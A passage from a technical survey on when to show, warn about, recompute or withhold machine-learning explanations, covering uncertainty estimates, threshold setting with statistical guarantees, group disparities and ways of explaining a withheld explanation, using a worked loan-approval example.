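In the 2025 version, Stradiotti and colleagues also suggested using the rejector as a penalty during training to correct biased models. This is riskier than using it as a filter, because a model could reduce the penalty by producing explanations that look better while still relying on the same features.

### Selective Explanations: detecting poor approximations

REX rejects a poor explanation without trying to improve it. *Selective Explanations*, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, addresses a narrower problem that more computation can solve. Exact Shapley values require 2^d runs of the classifier for d features, which is 4,096 for 12 features and about 3 × 10^17 for 58. A sampling method needs far fewer runs, for example 12 × 12 + 1 = 145 with 12 random orderings of 12 features. An amortised explainer, a separate model trained to predict the attributions in a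 single step, is faster still, but some of its predictions are badly wrong.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the error in two ways. The first is to train 20 amortised explainers from different random starting points and measure how much their attributions vary. The explainers are all trained on the same data, so their attributions can be similar and still be wrong. The second is to train a model to predict the squared difference between the amortised attribution and a sampled one. The sampled attributions contain noise, so this estimate will be high where sampling is noisy as well as where the amortised explainer is wrong.

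The designer then chooses a coverage, α, here the share of cases left to the fast explainer. The software sets the threshold so that at least this share of a calibration set falls below it. With α at 0.8, about 20% of cases get extra computation. In the example with 12 features, this would average about 30 runs per case instead of 145.

The next table shows how well the estimates identify good approximations. It compares the fast explainer's average squared error over all cases with its error on the half with the highest estimated quality.

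| Dataset | All cases | Most trusted 50% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, census records | 0.014 | 0.003 | 79% |
| News articles | 0.032 | 0.025 | 22% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Toxigen, toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 | 78% |

On the two text datasets, sorting the cases by the learned estimate worked almost as well as sorting them by their true errors. These results are more convincing than REX's because they are measured against Shapley values computed with many runs, which do not depend on anyone's opinion.

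For the remaining cases, the method combines the fast attribution with a sampled one:

combined attribution = λ · fast + (1 - λ) · sampled.

It divides the cases into groups with similar estimated error and picks the best λ for each group. To see why combining helps, suppose the fast attribution has an average squared error of 0.02, the sampled one has 0.01, and the errors are independent and average zero. The best λ is 1/3, and the combined attribution has an average squared error of about 0.0067, lower than either.

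Combining the fast and sampled attributions matters most when the sampled ones, which are slower to compute, are less accurate. On the news and Toxigen data, the sampled attributions had larger errors than the fast ones, so switching to them made the explanations worse, while combining the two made them better. A designer who plans to recompute doubtful explanations should therefore check that the second method is better on those cases. On Yelp reviews, recomputing 20% of cases helped the worst explanations most. By rank correlation with the accurate attributions, the worst 4% afterwards were better than the worst 10% had been before.

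The method corrects only for approximation error. If the fast explainer reproduced C's Shapley values exactly, its error would be zero and the software would show the attribution. Nothing would indicate to C that the attribution depends on how the model extrapolates from very little data.

### Intervals around attributions

A method can also report how uncertain each attribution is and let the designer decide what to do about it. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), by Slack and colleagues, introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and SHAP that give a credible interval for each feature instead of a single number. The interval is a range that should contain the attribution with a stated probability.

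These intervals reflect the limited number of altered inputs, so they shrink as the method runs the classifier on more of them. Slack and colleagues use this to estimate "perturbations-to-go", the number of further altered inputs needed to reach a chosen width. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. If 200 altered inputs give income an interval 0.2 wide and the bank wants 0.05, it needs about 16 times as many, or 3,000 more. The bank can compare this number with its computing budget before deciding whether to recompute the explanation or withhold it.

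An explanation can have a narrow interval and still describe the model poorly. Suppose a model approves only applicants with an income between -0.5 and 0.5, and an applicant has an income of 0. Raising or lowering that income far enough leads to refusal, but the best straight line through the results is flat. LIME would therefore give income a score of about zero, and more samples would narrow the interval around this misleading value.

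Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, describe intervals with a different source. Their method, Calibrated Explanations, starts from a set of labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. For a new applicant, it works as follows:

1. Fit a rising curve that turns the classifier's scores into observed frequencies. Do this twice, once as if the new applicant had defaulted and once as if the applicant had repaid. The two curves give a lower probability p_low and an upper probability p_high.
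2. Combine them into one estimate, p = p_high/(1 - p_low + p_high).
3. Change one feature at a time and repeat the calculation. The feature's weight is p minus the new estimate, and its interval is p minus the new upper and lower probabilities.

The table applies this to applicant B with invented probabilities. B's own range is 0.68 to 0.76, so p is 0.704.

| Feature changed | New range | New estimate | Weight | Interval for the weight |
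|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.514 | 0.190 | 0.134 to 0.244 |
| History | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.661 | 0.043 | -0.036 to 0.084 |

Income clearly counts in B's favour. History probably does too, but its interval includes zero, so its direction is uncertain. The intervals may be too narrow, because step 3 subtracts from the single estimate of 0.704 without accounting for B's own range. If the calculation included both ranges in full, income's interval would run from 0.11 to 0.30.

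The fast version alters the calibration cases once, in advance, instead of altering each applicant's features. Across 25 datasets, it took an average of 0.002 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.220 for the original. However, it seems to give two applicants with the same score the same weights, even if one has a high income and the other a good credit history. This is because the curves use only the applicant's score, and the fast version never changes the applicant's features.

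### What an interval can detect

The original method is also limited because it relies on scores. B and C have nearly the same confidence, so step 1 gives them similar ranges, even though the bank has records of very few people like C. BayesSHAP would not flag C either, because enough samples would give a precise attribution for the bank's current model.

*But Are You Sure?* addresses this problem by constructing sets that, with high probability, contain the explanation of the best possible model, even though that model is unknown. For C, such a set should include the attributions from both loan models that fit the bank's records, so income could contribute anything from +1.4 to +2.4 and debt from -2.2 to -1.2.

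| Interval from | Uncertainty it reflects | What narrows it | Likely to be wide for C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP | sampling of altered inputs | more runs of the classifier | no |
| Calibrated Explanations | how scores translate into outcomes | more calibration cases with similar scores | no |
| *But Are You Sure?* | which model is best | more relevant training data | yes |

### Turning an interval into a threshold

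A simple rule would withhold the explanation if any interval were wider than a set limit. Another would withhold it if an interval included zero, but this test should apply only to the features that the explanation presents as important. Most models have some features that barely matter, so applying it to every feature would withhold nearly every explanation.

The software can also withhold part of an explanation. For B, it could show income and leave out history, or list both and mark the direction of history's effect as uncertain. If the intervals of two features overlap heavily, it could present them as equally important instead of ranking them. This would avoid the unstable SHAP rankings described in the previous section without hiding what the method can estimate reliably. Neither REX nor an input threshold can withhold only part of an explanation, because each accepts or rejects the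 whole explanation.

The Calibrated Explanations software package already lets users choose which cases to explain based on uncertainty. According to its *Reject Policy Guide*, one setting explains every case and flags the uncertain ones, another explains only the accepted cases, and a third explains only the rejected ones. The third setting is the opposite of an input threshold. The guide recommends it for building a human review queue, where staff need to understand the uncertain decisions.

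None of these settings is a quality threshold, though. The package accepts a case if conformal prediction leaves exactly one possible class at the chosen confidence level, which is 95% by default. It rejects the case if both classes or neither remain. An optional score also takes into account the width of an interval:

score = (1 - w) · interval width + w · default score,

with a recommended w between 0.3 and 0.7. As the guide describes it, the decision concerns the prediction and does not use the intervals around the feature weights. A designer who wants to withhold B's explanation because history's direction is uncertain would have to write that rule separately.

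### Show, warn, recompute or withhold

The choice between these responses depends on how likely the explanation is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong one does, and whether more computation would help. Suppose a good explanation is worth 1 to the user and a bad one does harm worth 3. If p is the chance that the explanation is bad, showing it has an expected value of

(1 - p) · 1 - p · 3 = 1 - 4p.

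Withholding has a value of 0, so showing the explanation is better if p is below 0.25. If the harm were 1 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.5.

Suppose two explanations each have a p of 0.4. One is a noisy SHAP estimate, and recomputing it lowers p to 0.1 but subtracts 0.2 from the net value. The other is C's explanation, used as evidence of what makes borrowers repay, and recomputing it leaves p unchanged. Suppose also that a warning makes some users more careful, which lowers the value of a good explanation to 0.8 and the harm from a bad one to 1.

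| Response | Noisy SHAP estimate | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|
| Show | -0.60 | -0.60 |
| Show with a warning | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Recompute, then show | 0.40 | -0.80 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Recomputing is the best response to noise but the worst for C. An overall quality score could be equally low for both, so it does not distinguish them. Mikriukov and colleagues propose using estimates of epistemic uncertainty to choose between less and more computationally demanding explanation methods. These estimates could flag C, but they do not measure the sampling noise in a particular SHAP run.

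The warning's advantage over withholding is small and depends on how people react. If the warning lowered the harm only to 2, showing the explanation with a warning would have a value of -0.32, and withholding would be better. If a warning makes users discount good and bad explanations equally, it shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same factor, so it can never make a harmful explanation worth showing.

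It therefore makes sense to test attributions for noise before deciding whether to withhold them. The software can run SHAP a few times or check the width of a BayesSHAP interval, then add samples if the results vary or the interval is wide. REX already uses ten runs to measure stability, so it could average them and score the result before sending the case to an expert. If the explanation is stable but still scores badly, more samples will not help. The problem is in the model, the data or the way the rejector scores explanations, and a person has to find out which.

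## Setting the threshold: coverage, reliability and guarantees

The comparison of responses in the previous section assigned a value of 0 to withholding an explanation, but an applicant who gets no reasons may lose something. The larger that loss, the lower the threshold for showing an explanation should be. The calculation adapts a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer.

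### Chow's rule and its adaptation

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and declining to predict costs c. If p is the probability that the predicted class is correct, a prediction costs 1 - p on average. The classifier should therefore answer only when

p > 1 - c.

In an example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier answers when p is above 0.8. The bank's model, if well calibrated, would decide on A and D and pass B and C to a loan officer. The exact value of p doesn't matter as long as it is on the correct side of 0.8, but according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

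For explanations, let q be the probability that an explanation is sound, meaning that it would pass whatever test of quality the bank has adopted. A sound explanation is worth v to the user, a bad one costs h, and silence costs c. Showing the explanation has an expected value of qv - (1 - q)h, and withholding it has a value of -c. The bank should show it when

q > (h - c)/(v + h).

With v = 0 and h = 1, this reduces to Chow's rule. With v = 1 and h = 9, the threshold is 0.9 if withholding an explanation does no harm and 0.6 if the harm is 3. If withholding an explanation does as much harm as showing a bad one, the threshold is 0 and the bank should show every explanation.

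The threshold can differ between applicants. Suppose q is 0.7 for both B, whom the bank approved, and D, whom it refused. If B loses nothing by not getting an explanation and D loses 3, the bank should withhold B's explanation and show D's. But D is also more likely to act on a bad explanation, for instance by paying off the wrong debt. If that raises h to 19 for D, D's threshold rises to 0.8 and the bank should withhold D's explanation too.

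### Estimating the chance that an explanation is sound

The q in this rule is about the explanation, whereas the classifier's confidence estimates the chance that the *prediction* is correct. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a case in which five models all predicted that a criminal defendant was high-risk, but their explanations disagreed. The paper scores each case by how well the models' explanations agree. It recommends reporting an explanation when the score is above 0.7, treating it as tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and sending the case to a person below 0.5. These cut-offs are easy to apply, but they don't account for the consequences of showing or withholding an explanation, and an agreement score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such explanations are sound.

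To estimate q from any score, the bank needs a set of explanations that someone has checked. It can sort them by score and count how many are sound at each level. The classifier's confidence can serve as the score if the bank converts it this way. With the sleep-stage classifier in the previous section, this would have given the more confident predictions a lower q.

### A thousand checked explanations

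Suppose the bank has checked 1,000 explanations and found 150 of them bad. The table shows what would happen at three invented thresholds on a quality score.

| Threshold | Shown | Bad among those shown | Coverage | Selective risk | Sound explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% | 0 |
| Moderate | 700 | 56 | 70% | 8% | 206 |
| Strict | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 458 |

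The strict threshold removes 142 bad explanations but also 458 of the 850 sound ones, more than three for every bad one.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It would be flat at 15% if the score ranked explanations at random, while a perfect ranking would let the bank show 850 explanations with no bad ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from a perfect ranking the selective classification gap. In this example, the gap is 8 percentage points at 70% coverage. For predictions, they trace the gap to five sources: classes that overlap in the data, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Rescaling the scores, which rarely changes their order, did little to close the gap. A bank would probably gain more from a score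 that uses new information about the explanation.

The best threshold depends on how much is lost by withholding an explanation. This table gives each threshold's total value when v = 1 and h = 9.

| Cost of silence | No threshold | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -500 | 140 | 320 |
| 1 | -500 | -160 | -280 |
| 3 | -500 | -760 | -1,480 |

Each threshold is best for one of the three penalties for withholding an explanation, because the penalty sets the bar that q must clear for an explanation to be worth showing. The moderate threshold shows 300 explanations that the strict one withholds, and 252 of them (84%) are sound. That is below the bar of 0.9 that applies when withholding carries no penalty, but above the bar of 0.8 that applies when the penalty is 1. Although 92% of all explanations shown at the moderate threshold are sound, this average should not be compared with the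 bar, because it includes stronger explanations that offset the weaker ones near the threshold.

Raising the threshold further also catches fewer bad explanations for the number withheld. The first 300 explanations withheld include 94 bad ones, and the next 300 include 48. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's general result for predictions, which is that under the best possible rule, the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. The last cases rejected have a chance of error equal to the threshold, so a stricter rule rejects more correct predictions for each error it avoids.

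Some researchers choose the threshold without considering how much harm different mistakes cause. Artelt and colleagues put theirs at the "knee" of the curve of accuracy against rejections, where the gain from rejecting more cases levels off. REX, the quality scorer in the previous section, matches its threshold to staff time or to the share of bad explanations. The knee is a reasonable default for comparing methods, as Artelt and colleagues did, but its position doesn't change when withholding an explanation becomes more harmful.

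### From a sample to an upper bound

The 2% selective risk at the strict threshold comes from one sample of 400 explanations, which could have been a lucky one. The bank can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be by finding the rate b at which 8 or fewer bad explanations would turn up only 5% of the time:

Σ C(400, j)·b^j·(1 - b)^(400 - j) = 0.05, for j from 0 to 8.

The solution is about 3.6%. If many banks followed this procedure, at most 5% would get a bound below their true selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this bound for predictions and note that it is the tightest possible for a single classifier. The bound requires the checked cases to be a random sample from the same population as future cases. The bank also can't reuse explanations it used to train the quality score.

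Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes a maximum error rate from the user and searches for the threshold that gives the highest coverage within that limit. They tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, using about 25,000 labelled photographs to set each threshold and a similar number to test it. The method guaranteed the error limit with 99.9% confidence.

| Maximum error rate | Error rate on test photographs | Coverage |
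|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 96% |

The error rate stayed within the limit each time and was usually close to it, so the bound wasted little coverage. Explanations would be harder to certify this way because a person may have to check each one, whereas ImageNet comes with labels, and few banks would pay for 25,000 checks.

### Trying several thresholds

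The 3.6% bound is valid only if the bank chose the strict threshold before checking the explanations. If it tries three thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, it has three chances to get a good result by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With three thresholds, each gets 1.67%, and the bound for 8 in 400 rises to 4.1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search halves the range of candidates at each step, so with 1,000 explanations it takes 10 steps, and the bound is 4.6%. Trying 100 thresholds would raise it to about 5.5%.

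*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a less wasteful method, fixed-sequence testing. If the bank wants a selective risk of at most 10%, it lists its thresholds in order before looking at the results, here from the strictest to the loosest. It then tests each threshold in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure.

| Threshold | Bad among those shown | Bound without correction | Bound with Bonferroni for three |
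|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 400 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Moderate | 56 of 700 | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| None | 150 of 1,000 | 17.0% | 17.6% |

When the thresholds are tested in a fixed sequence, the strict and moderate ones both pass, so the bank can show 70% of its explanations. With Bonferroni, only the strict one passes, and coverage falls to 40%. Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests. To make a false claim, the bank would have to pass the first threshold on the list whose true risk is above 10%, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found large gains over Bonferroni in their experiments.

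An outside auditor has the opposite problem when a vendor claims that *some* permitted setting of its software answers at least 90% of cases with an error rate of at most 10%. To refute this, the auditor must show that every permitted setting fails. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) explain in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* that the auditor can test each setting separately without correcting for multiple tests. If the claim is true, at least one setting meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only by failing that setting by mistake.

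The auditor does need more data as the number of permitted settings grows, because the best-looking one is increasingly likely to look good by chance. For rules made of up to K intervals of the score, the required sample is roughly proportional to

K(1 - κ)/(κγ²),

where κ is the coverage the vendor promises and γ is the margin by which every setting misses the error target. A vendor that promises high coverage has little freedom in what to leave out, so its claim is easier to check. In simulations with K = 4, the extra data needed for the wider choice was 4.4 times smaller at a promised coverage of 90% than at 50%.

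### Conformal guarantees

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from sets of classes to average losses. Its standard theorem applies to losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that selective risk can move either way, because accepting a correct answer lowers it and accepting an incorrect one raises it. Selective risk is also harder to control because its denominator, the number of accepted cases, is random (*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, 2026).

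*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers guarantees for selective risk and for marginal risk, which counts the harm from accepted cases as a share of all cases. At the strict threshold, 8 of the 1,000 explanations are both bad and shown, so the marginal risk is 0.8% and the selective risk is 2%. If the bank instead showed only 10 explanations and all were bad, marginal risk would be 1% and selective risk 100%. Marginal risk suits a bank with a fixed budget for complaints, but selective risk is more relevant to the person reading an explanation.

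To control marginal risk, Bai and Jin use labelled cases to calculate a number E, called an e-value, for each new case. Let L be 1 if the explanation is bad and 0 if it is sound. E is never negative and is constructed so that L·E averages at most 1. The software shows the explanation only if E is at least 1/α. For every explanation shown, αE is at least 1, so L is at most α·L·E. The harm from shown explanations, averaged over all cases, is therefore at most α. The same argument works when L measures partial harm between 0 and 1. For selective risk, Bai and Jin compare the e-values of a whole batch of new cases.

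The proof assumes only that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds even when the quality score is poor, though a poor score lowers coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial bound limits the risk at the threshold the user selects, except in a small share of unlucky samples, whereas Bai and Jin limit the average risk over possible samples. Under Bai and Jin's guarantee, a bank with an unlucky set of labelled cases could therefore have a higher risk for as long as it relied on them. Their selective risk also counts a batch with no accepted cases as zero, so software that never explained anything would satisfy the guarantee. For this reason, a vendor that quotes a risk limit should also quote the coverage.

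### How one threshold affects different groups

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 explanations are for applicants from the region where the bank has always lent, and 200 are for applicants from a region it entered recently.

| Threshold | Old region: shown | Bad | Selective risk | New region: shown | Bad | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 | 12.5% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Moderate | 600 | 36 | 6% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
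| Strict | 380 | 4 | 1.1% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The totals are the same as before, but at the strict threshold only 10% of applicants in the new region see an explanation, and 4 of the 20 explanations shown are bad. The binomial upper bound on the rate of bad explanations is 40% for this group, compared with 3.6% for all applicants.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested the effect of withholding uncertain predictions on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, on which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the gains were smallest for the groups with low accuracy. On MultiNLI, a language task, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour,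 the worst group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more predictions.

A confidence threshold can lower accuracy for a group if the model is confidently wrong about it. Jones and colleagues analyse the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as negative when the prediction is wrong. Confidence is measured on a log-odds scale where 0 stands for a probability of 0.5. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in the first group and on -0.25 in the second. Without a threshold, accuracy is 84% in the first group and 40% in the second. A threshold of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, raises accuracy to 96% in the first group but lowers it to 32% in the second, where the model's most confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

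In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, keeping only the 25% of gastrointestinal images with the most certain predictions raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormalities among the images kept, and most of the remaining abnormal cases were in the 75% sent to experts.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that a single threshold gives every group equal coverage, whatever its value, only if the confidence score has the same distribution in every group. They tested three models that classify photographs by comparing them with text descriptions, with thresholds set to answer about 80% of cases. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, they first measured confidence as the gap between the two highest class scores. Coverage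 of the least-covered group was then 13 to 22 percentage points below the average, partly because the background affected the gap. Using the highest class score alone reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with a crude alternative, the original score with random noise added. Noise makes coverage more equal by making selection more arbitrary. For one of the three models on NICO++, the highest class score did no better than noise. Comparison with noise is a good check for any method claimed to make abstention fairer.

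These experiments withheld predictions, but the quality of explanations also differs between groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets and found that such differences were more likely with complex models, and more likely with SHAP than with some other methods. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that the differences grew when the groups' data differed more and when the model lacked relevant features. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns of "double jeopardy" in medicine, where the patients most exposed to biased predictions also get the least reliable explanations.

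An accurate quality threshold would leave some groups with fewer explanations, even if nobody meant to disadvantage them. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that withholding uncertain predictions can amount to unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom even though the threshold is formally neutral. They expect lenders' models to be less certain about people whose credit histories are thin because of past discrimination.

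### Separate thresholds and their price

The bank could set a separate threshold for each region, but it would need enough checked explanations from each group. If none of n checked explanations is bad, the 95% upper bound b on selective risk satisfies (1 - b)^n = 0.05. Certifying a selective risk of 10% therefore takes at least 29 explanations, 5% takes 59 and 2% takes 149. Only 20 explanations pass the strict threshold in the new region, which is too few to certify 10% even if all of them are sound. Certifying small subgroups, such as older applicants within the new region, would be harder still.

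Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arrange groups of questions in a tree, for example by subject and then by difficulty. Each question is tested against the threshold of its most specific group first, and falls back to a broader group if that group has no threshold or doesn't accept the question. On a test of science questions, this kept the error rate within its limit in every trial for two of three models. But the share of questions those two models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder test, some models answered no questions with this method.

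Their guarantee also looks too strong. The method tests 100 candidate thresholds for each group and takes the most permissive one that passes, but it corrects only for the number of groups. By the reasoning in *Learn then Test*, it also needs to correct for the number of thresholds or test them in a fixed sequence.

Two other remedies change what happens before the threshold. Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, and withholding uncertain predictions then improved accuracy for all groups. Training this way requires knowing each person's group. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that can reject a prediction for being unfair as well as for being uncertain. The software looks for patterns such as a group with the same education as others but far worse predictions,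 compares the person with similar people from a favoured group, and gives the reviewer the pattern it found. But if a prediction seems both unfair and uncertain, the software reverses it without a review, which is hard to justify for a loan.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

All these bounds assume that new cases resemble the checked ones. Suppose the bank keeps its strict threshold and expands until half its applicants are from the new region. Of every 1,000 applicants, about 238 from the old region and 50 from the new one would see an explanation, and about 12 or 13 of those explanations would be bad. Selective risk would be 4.3%, above the bound of 3.6%, even though explanations had not become worse in either region. In Salem and colleagues' experiments, a moderate change in the mix of groups made a single threshold exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

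Bai and Jin extend their method to cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. This extension could cover the bank's expansion if the bank can estimate how the mix has changed. It would not cover a retrained model, because retraining can change the explanations. The bank would then have to check a new sample.

Even when its assumptions hold, the bound applies to explanations as a group. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) notes that conformal methods control average risk but do not guarantee that a particular output is reliable. If A's explanation passes the strict threshold, it may still be bad, so the bank should not label it "98% reliable". An applicant from the new region could pass the same threshold and still have a one-in-five chance of a bad explanation.

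The bound also depends on what counts as a bad explanation. If a second loan officer applied a stricter standard and rejected 16 of the 400 explanations instead of 8, the bound would rise from 3.6% to 6.0%. If the officers couldn't agree on a standard, there would be no agreed count from which to calculate the bound.

One solution is to choose a test that software can run. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) treats an explanation as adequate if the highlighted part of an image is enough to reproduce the classifier's prediction, and lets the user set how reliably this must hold. Earlier conformal methods needed a set of known correct explanations, which often doesn't exist. The new method's guarantee covers only the property tested, so an explanation that highlighted the plate and table instead of the pizza could pass if those pixels were enough for the classifier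 to predict "pizza".

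## What to tell the user when an explanation is withheld

A bank with an input threshold of 0.9 will approve applicant B, with a confidence of 0.731, but show no reasons. It can leave the explanation blank, say that a rule blocked it, or say why the rule blocked it. Researchers have built several methods for the last option. They designed them for classifiers that decline to make a prediction, but many need only a certainty score r(x) and a threshold θ, so a bank could also apply them to withheld explanations.

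### What would have brought an explanation

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, look for the smallest change to the input that would have reached the threshold:

min ‖x - x′‖₁ subject to r(x′) ≥ θ.

The distance here is the sum of the absolute changes. For B, the smallest change is to raise income alone, from 0.5 to about 1.1. That raises the score S to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.9. The bank could tell B that it would have given an explanation if B's income had been about 0.6 higher.

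This is true but nearly useless to B, who already has the loan. It describes the bank's software more than B's application.

The method gives an absurd result for D, whom the bank refused with a confidence of 0.818. It accepts any class that reaches the threshold, and the nearest such case is a more confident refusal, so D would learn that an income 0.35 lower would have brought an explanation. An approval with a confidence of 0.9 would require an income 1.85 higher, although a rise of 0.75 is enough to get the loan.

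The advice for C is misleading in another way. Raising C's income by 0.5, to 1.7, brings the confidence to 0.9 but leaves debt at 1.2. That moves C even further from the customers in the bank's records, so the software would show an explanation based on even less evidence.

A different certainty score can avoid this. Learning vector quantization, the type of classifier in the paper's title, stores a few typical cases for each class and gives a new case the class of the nearest one. One of its certainty scores is

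r(x) = (d₋ - d₊)/(d₋ + d₊),

where d₊ is the squared distance to the nearest typical case and d₋ is the squared distance to the nearest one of another class. Distances of 1 and 4 give a score of 0.6, while distances of 100 and 110 give 0.05. The score is therefore low for unusual cases as well as for close decisions, and a counterfactual would tend to move C back towards ordinary customers.

An explanation of why the model rejected an input is probably most useful to experts. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues give the example of software for early cancer detection that rejects a patient's sample because of an unusual combination of blood values. A doctor who learns this can repeat the measurement.

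Artelt and colleagues extended the idea to any classifier in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*. Their method generates cases near the rejected one, checks which of them the system also rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree provides either a list of important features or a counterfactual. They tested the method by adding noise to 30% of the features and explaining the cases that the system rejected only because of the noise, so they knew the true cause. Depending on the dataset and classifier, the feature lists recovered 18% to 58% of the altered features on average, and the counterfactuals 4% to 50%. The counterfactuals' low recovery is partly unavoidable, because a typical one changed only about one feature. Even so, a doctor who relied on a counterfactual to decide which measurement to repeat would often miss some of the faulty ones.

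### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual describes a change that would have made no difference. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) search for a changed input that the system still rejects with at least as much certainty as before. They prefer inputs that differ a lot from the original but in few features. To get several semifactuals for one case, they penalise changing the same features again.

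B could receive three:

- Even if your income had been 0.5 higher, we would have shown no explanation.
- Even if your credit history had been 1.1 better, we would have shown no explanation.
- Even if your debt had been 1.1 lower, we would have shown no explanation.

All three are true, since the confidence would have been 0.88, 0.89 and 0.89. But together they imply that nothing B could do would matter, which is false because the confidence would have been 0.96 with both the higher income and the better history. Artelt and Hammer acknowledge that semifactuals have an "evil" use, persuading people that they must accept a decision, and suggest adding a counterfactual that shows what would change the decision.

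The experiments covered three types of classifier on four datasets and did not involve users. In seven of the twelve combinations, at least 98% of the results were valid semifactuals, but in the two worst the figures were 40% and 49%. Software should therefore check each result before showing it.

### Rejecting cases that are close to a different decision

*L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2024) uses the same calculation to reject a case and to explain the rejection. It generates rules that would change the classifier's decision, applies them to the case, and measures the distance to the nearest resulting counterfactual. If the distance is below a threshold, the system rejects the case and reports how small a change would have altered the outcome.

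In the loan model, the straight-line distance to the decision boundary is |S|/√6, so a distance threshold of 0.90 is the same as a confidence threshold of 0.9. B is 0.41 from the boundary. B learns that an income slightly more than 0.5 lower would have led to a refusal, which is much more informative than learning what would have brought an explanation.

The message is also a counterfactual explanation of the approval, which the bank had decided to withhold. For D, the equivalent message is that an income 0.75 higher would have led to approval, which is ordinary recourse. A bank that withholds only attributions can consistently give such messages. If it withholds explanations because it distrusts the model near the boundary, it has no better reason to trust these messages than the explanations it withholds.

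The published results are preliminary and concern accuracy, not the explanations. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but the system rejected 60% of the 200 test cases. Punzi and colleagues had capped rejections at 60%, so this was close to the limit. On the Adult census data, the system rejected 0.5% of cases and accuracy barely changed.

### The fewest features that guarantee a rejection

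Abductive explanations can also cover rejection. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, present MINABRO, a method for linear models that reject any case whose score lies between two thresholds, t₋ and t₊. It finds the smallest set of feature values that keeps the score in this range whatever the other features are. A set E qualifies if

s_max(E) ≤ t₊ and s_min(E) ≥ t₋,

where s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores possible once the values in E are fixed. For a linear model, both take only a few additions, because each free feature goes to one end of its range. A solver then looks for the smallest E.

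With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier's confidence is too low when the score S is between -2.197 and 2.197. If the bank fixes B's income and debt, history can still move S anywhere from -1.4 to 2.6, which exceeds the upper limit. S can also leave the range if debt or income varies instead, so B's explanation lists all three features and doesn't show B which one mattered. An applicant exactly on the decision boundary, with an income of 0.5, an average history and a debt of 1, gets a shorter explanation that lists only income and debt, because history can move S only between -2 and 2.

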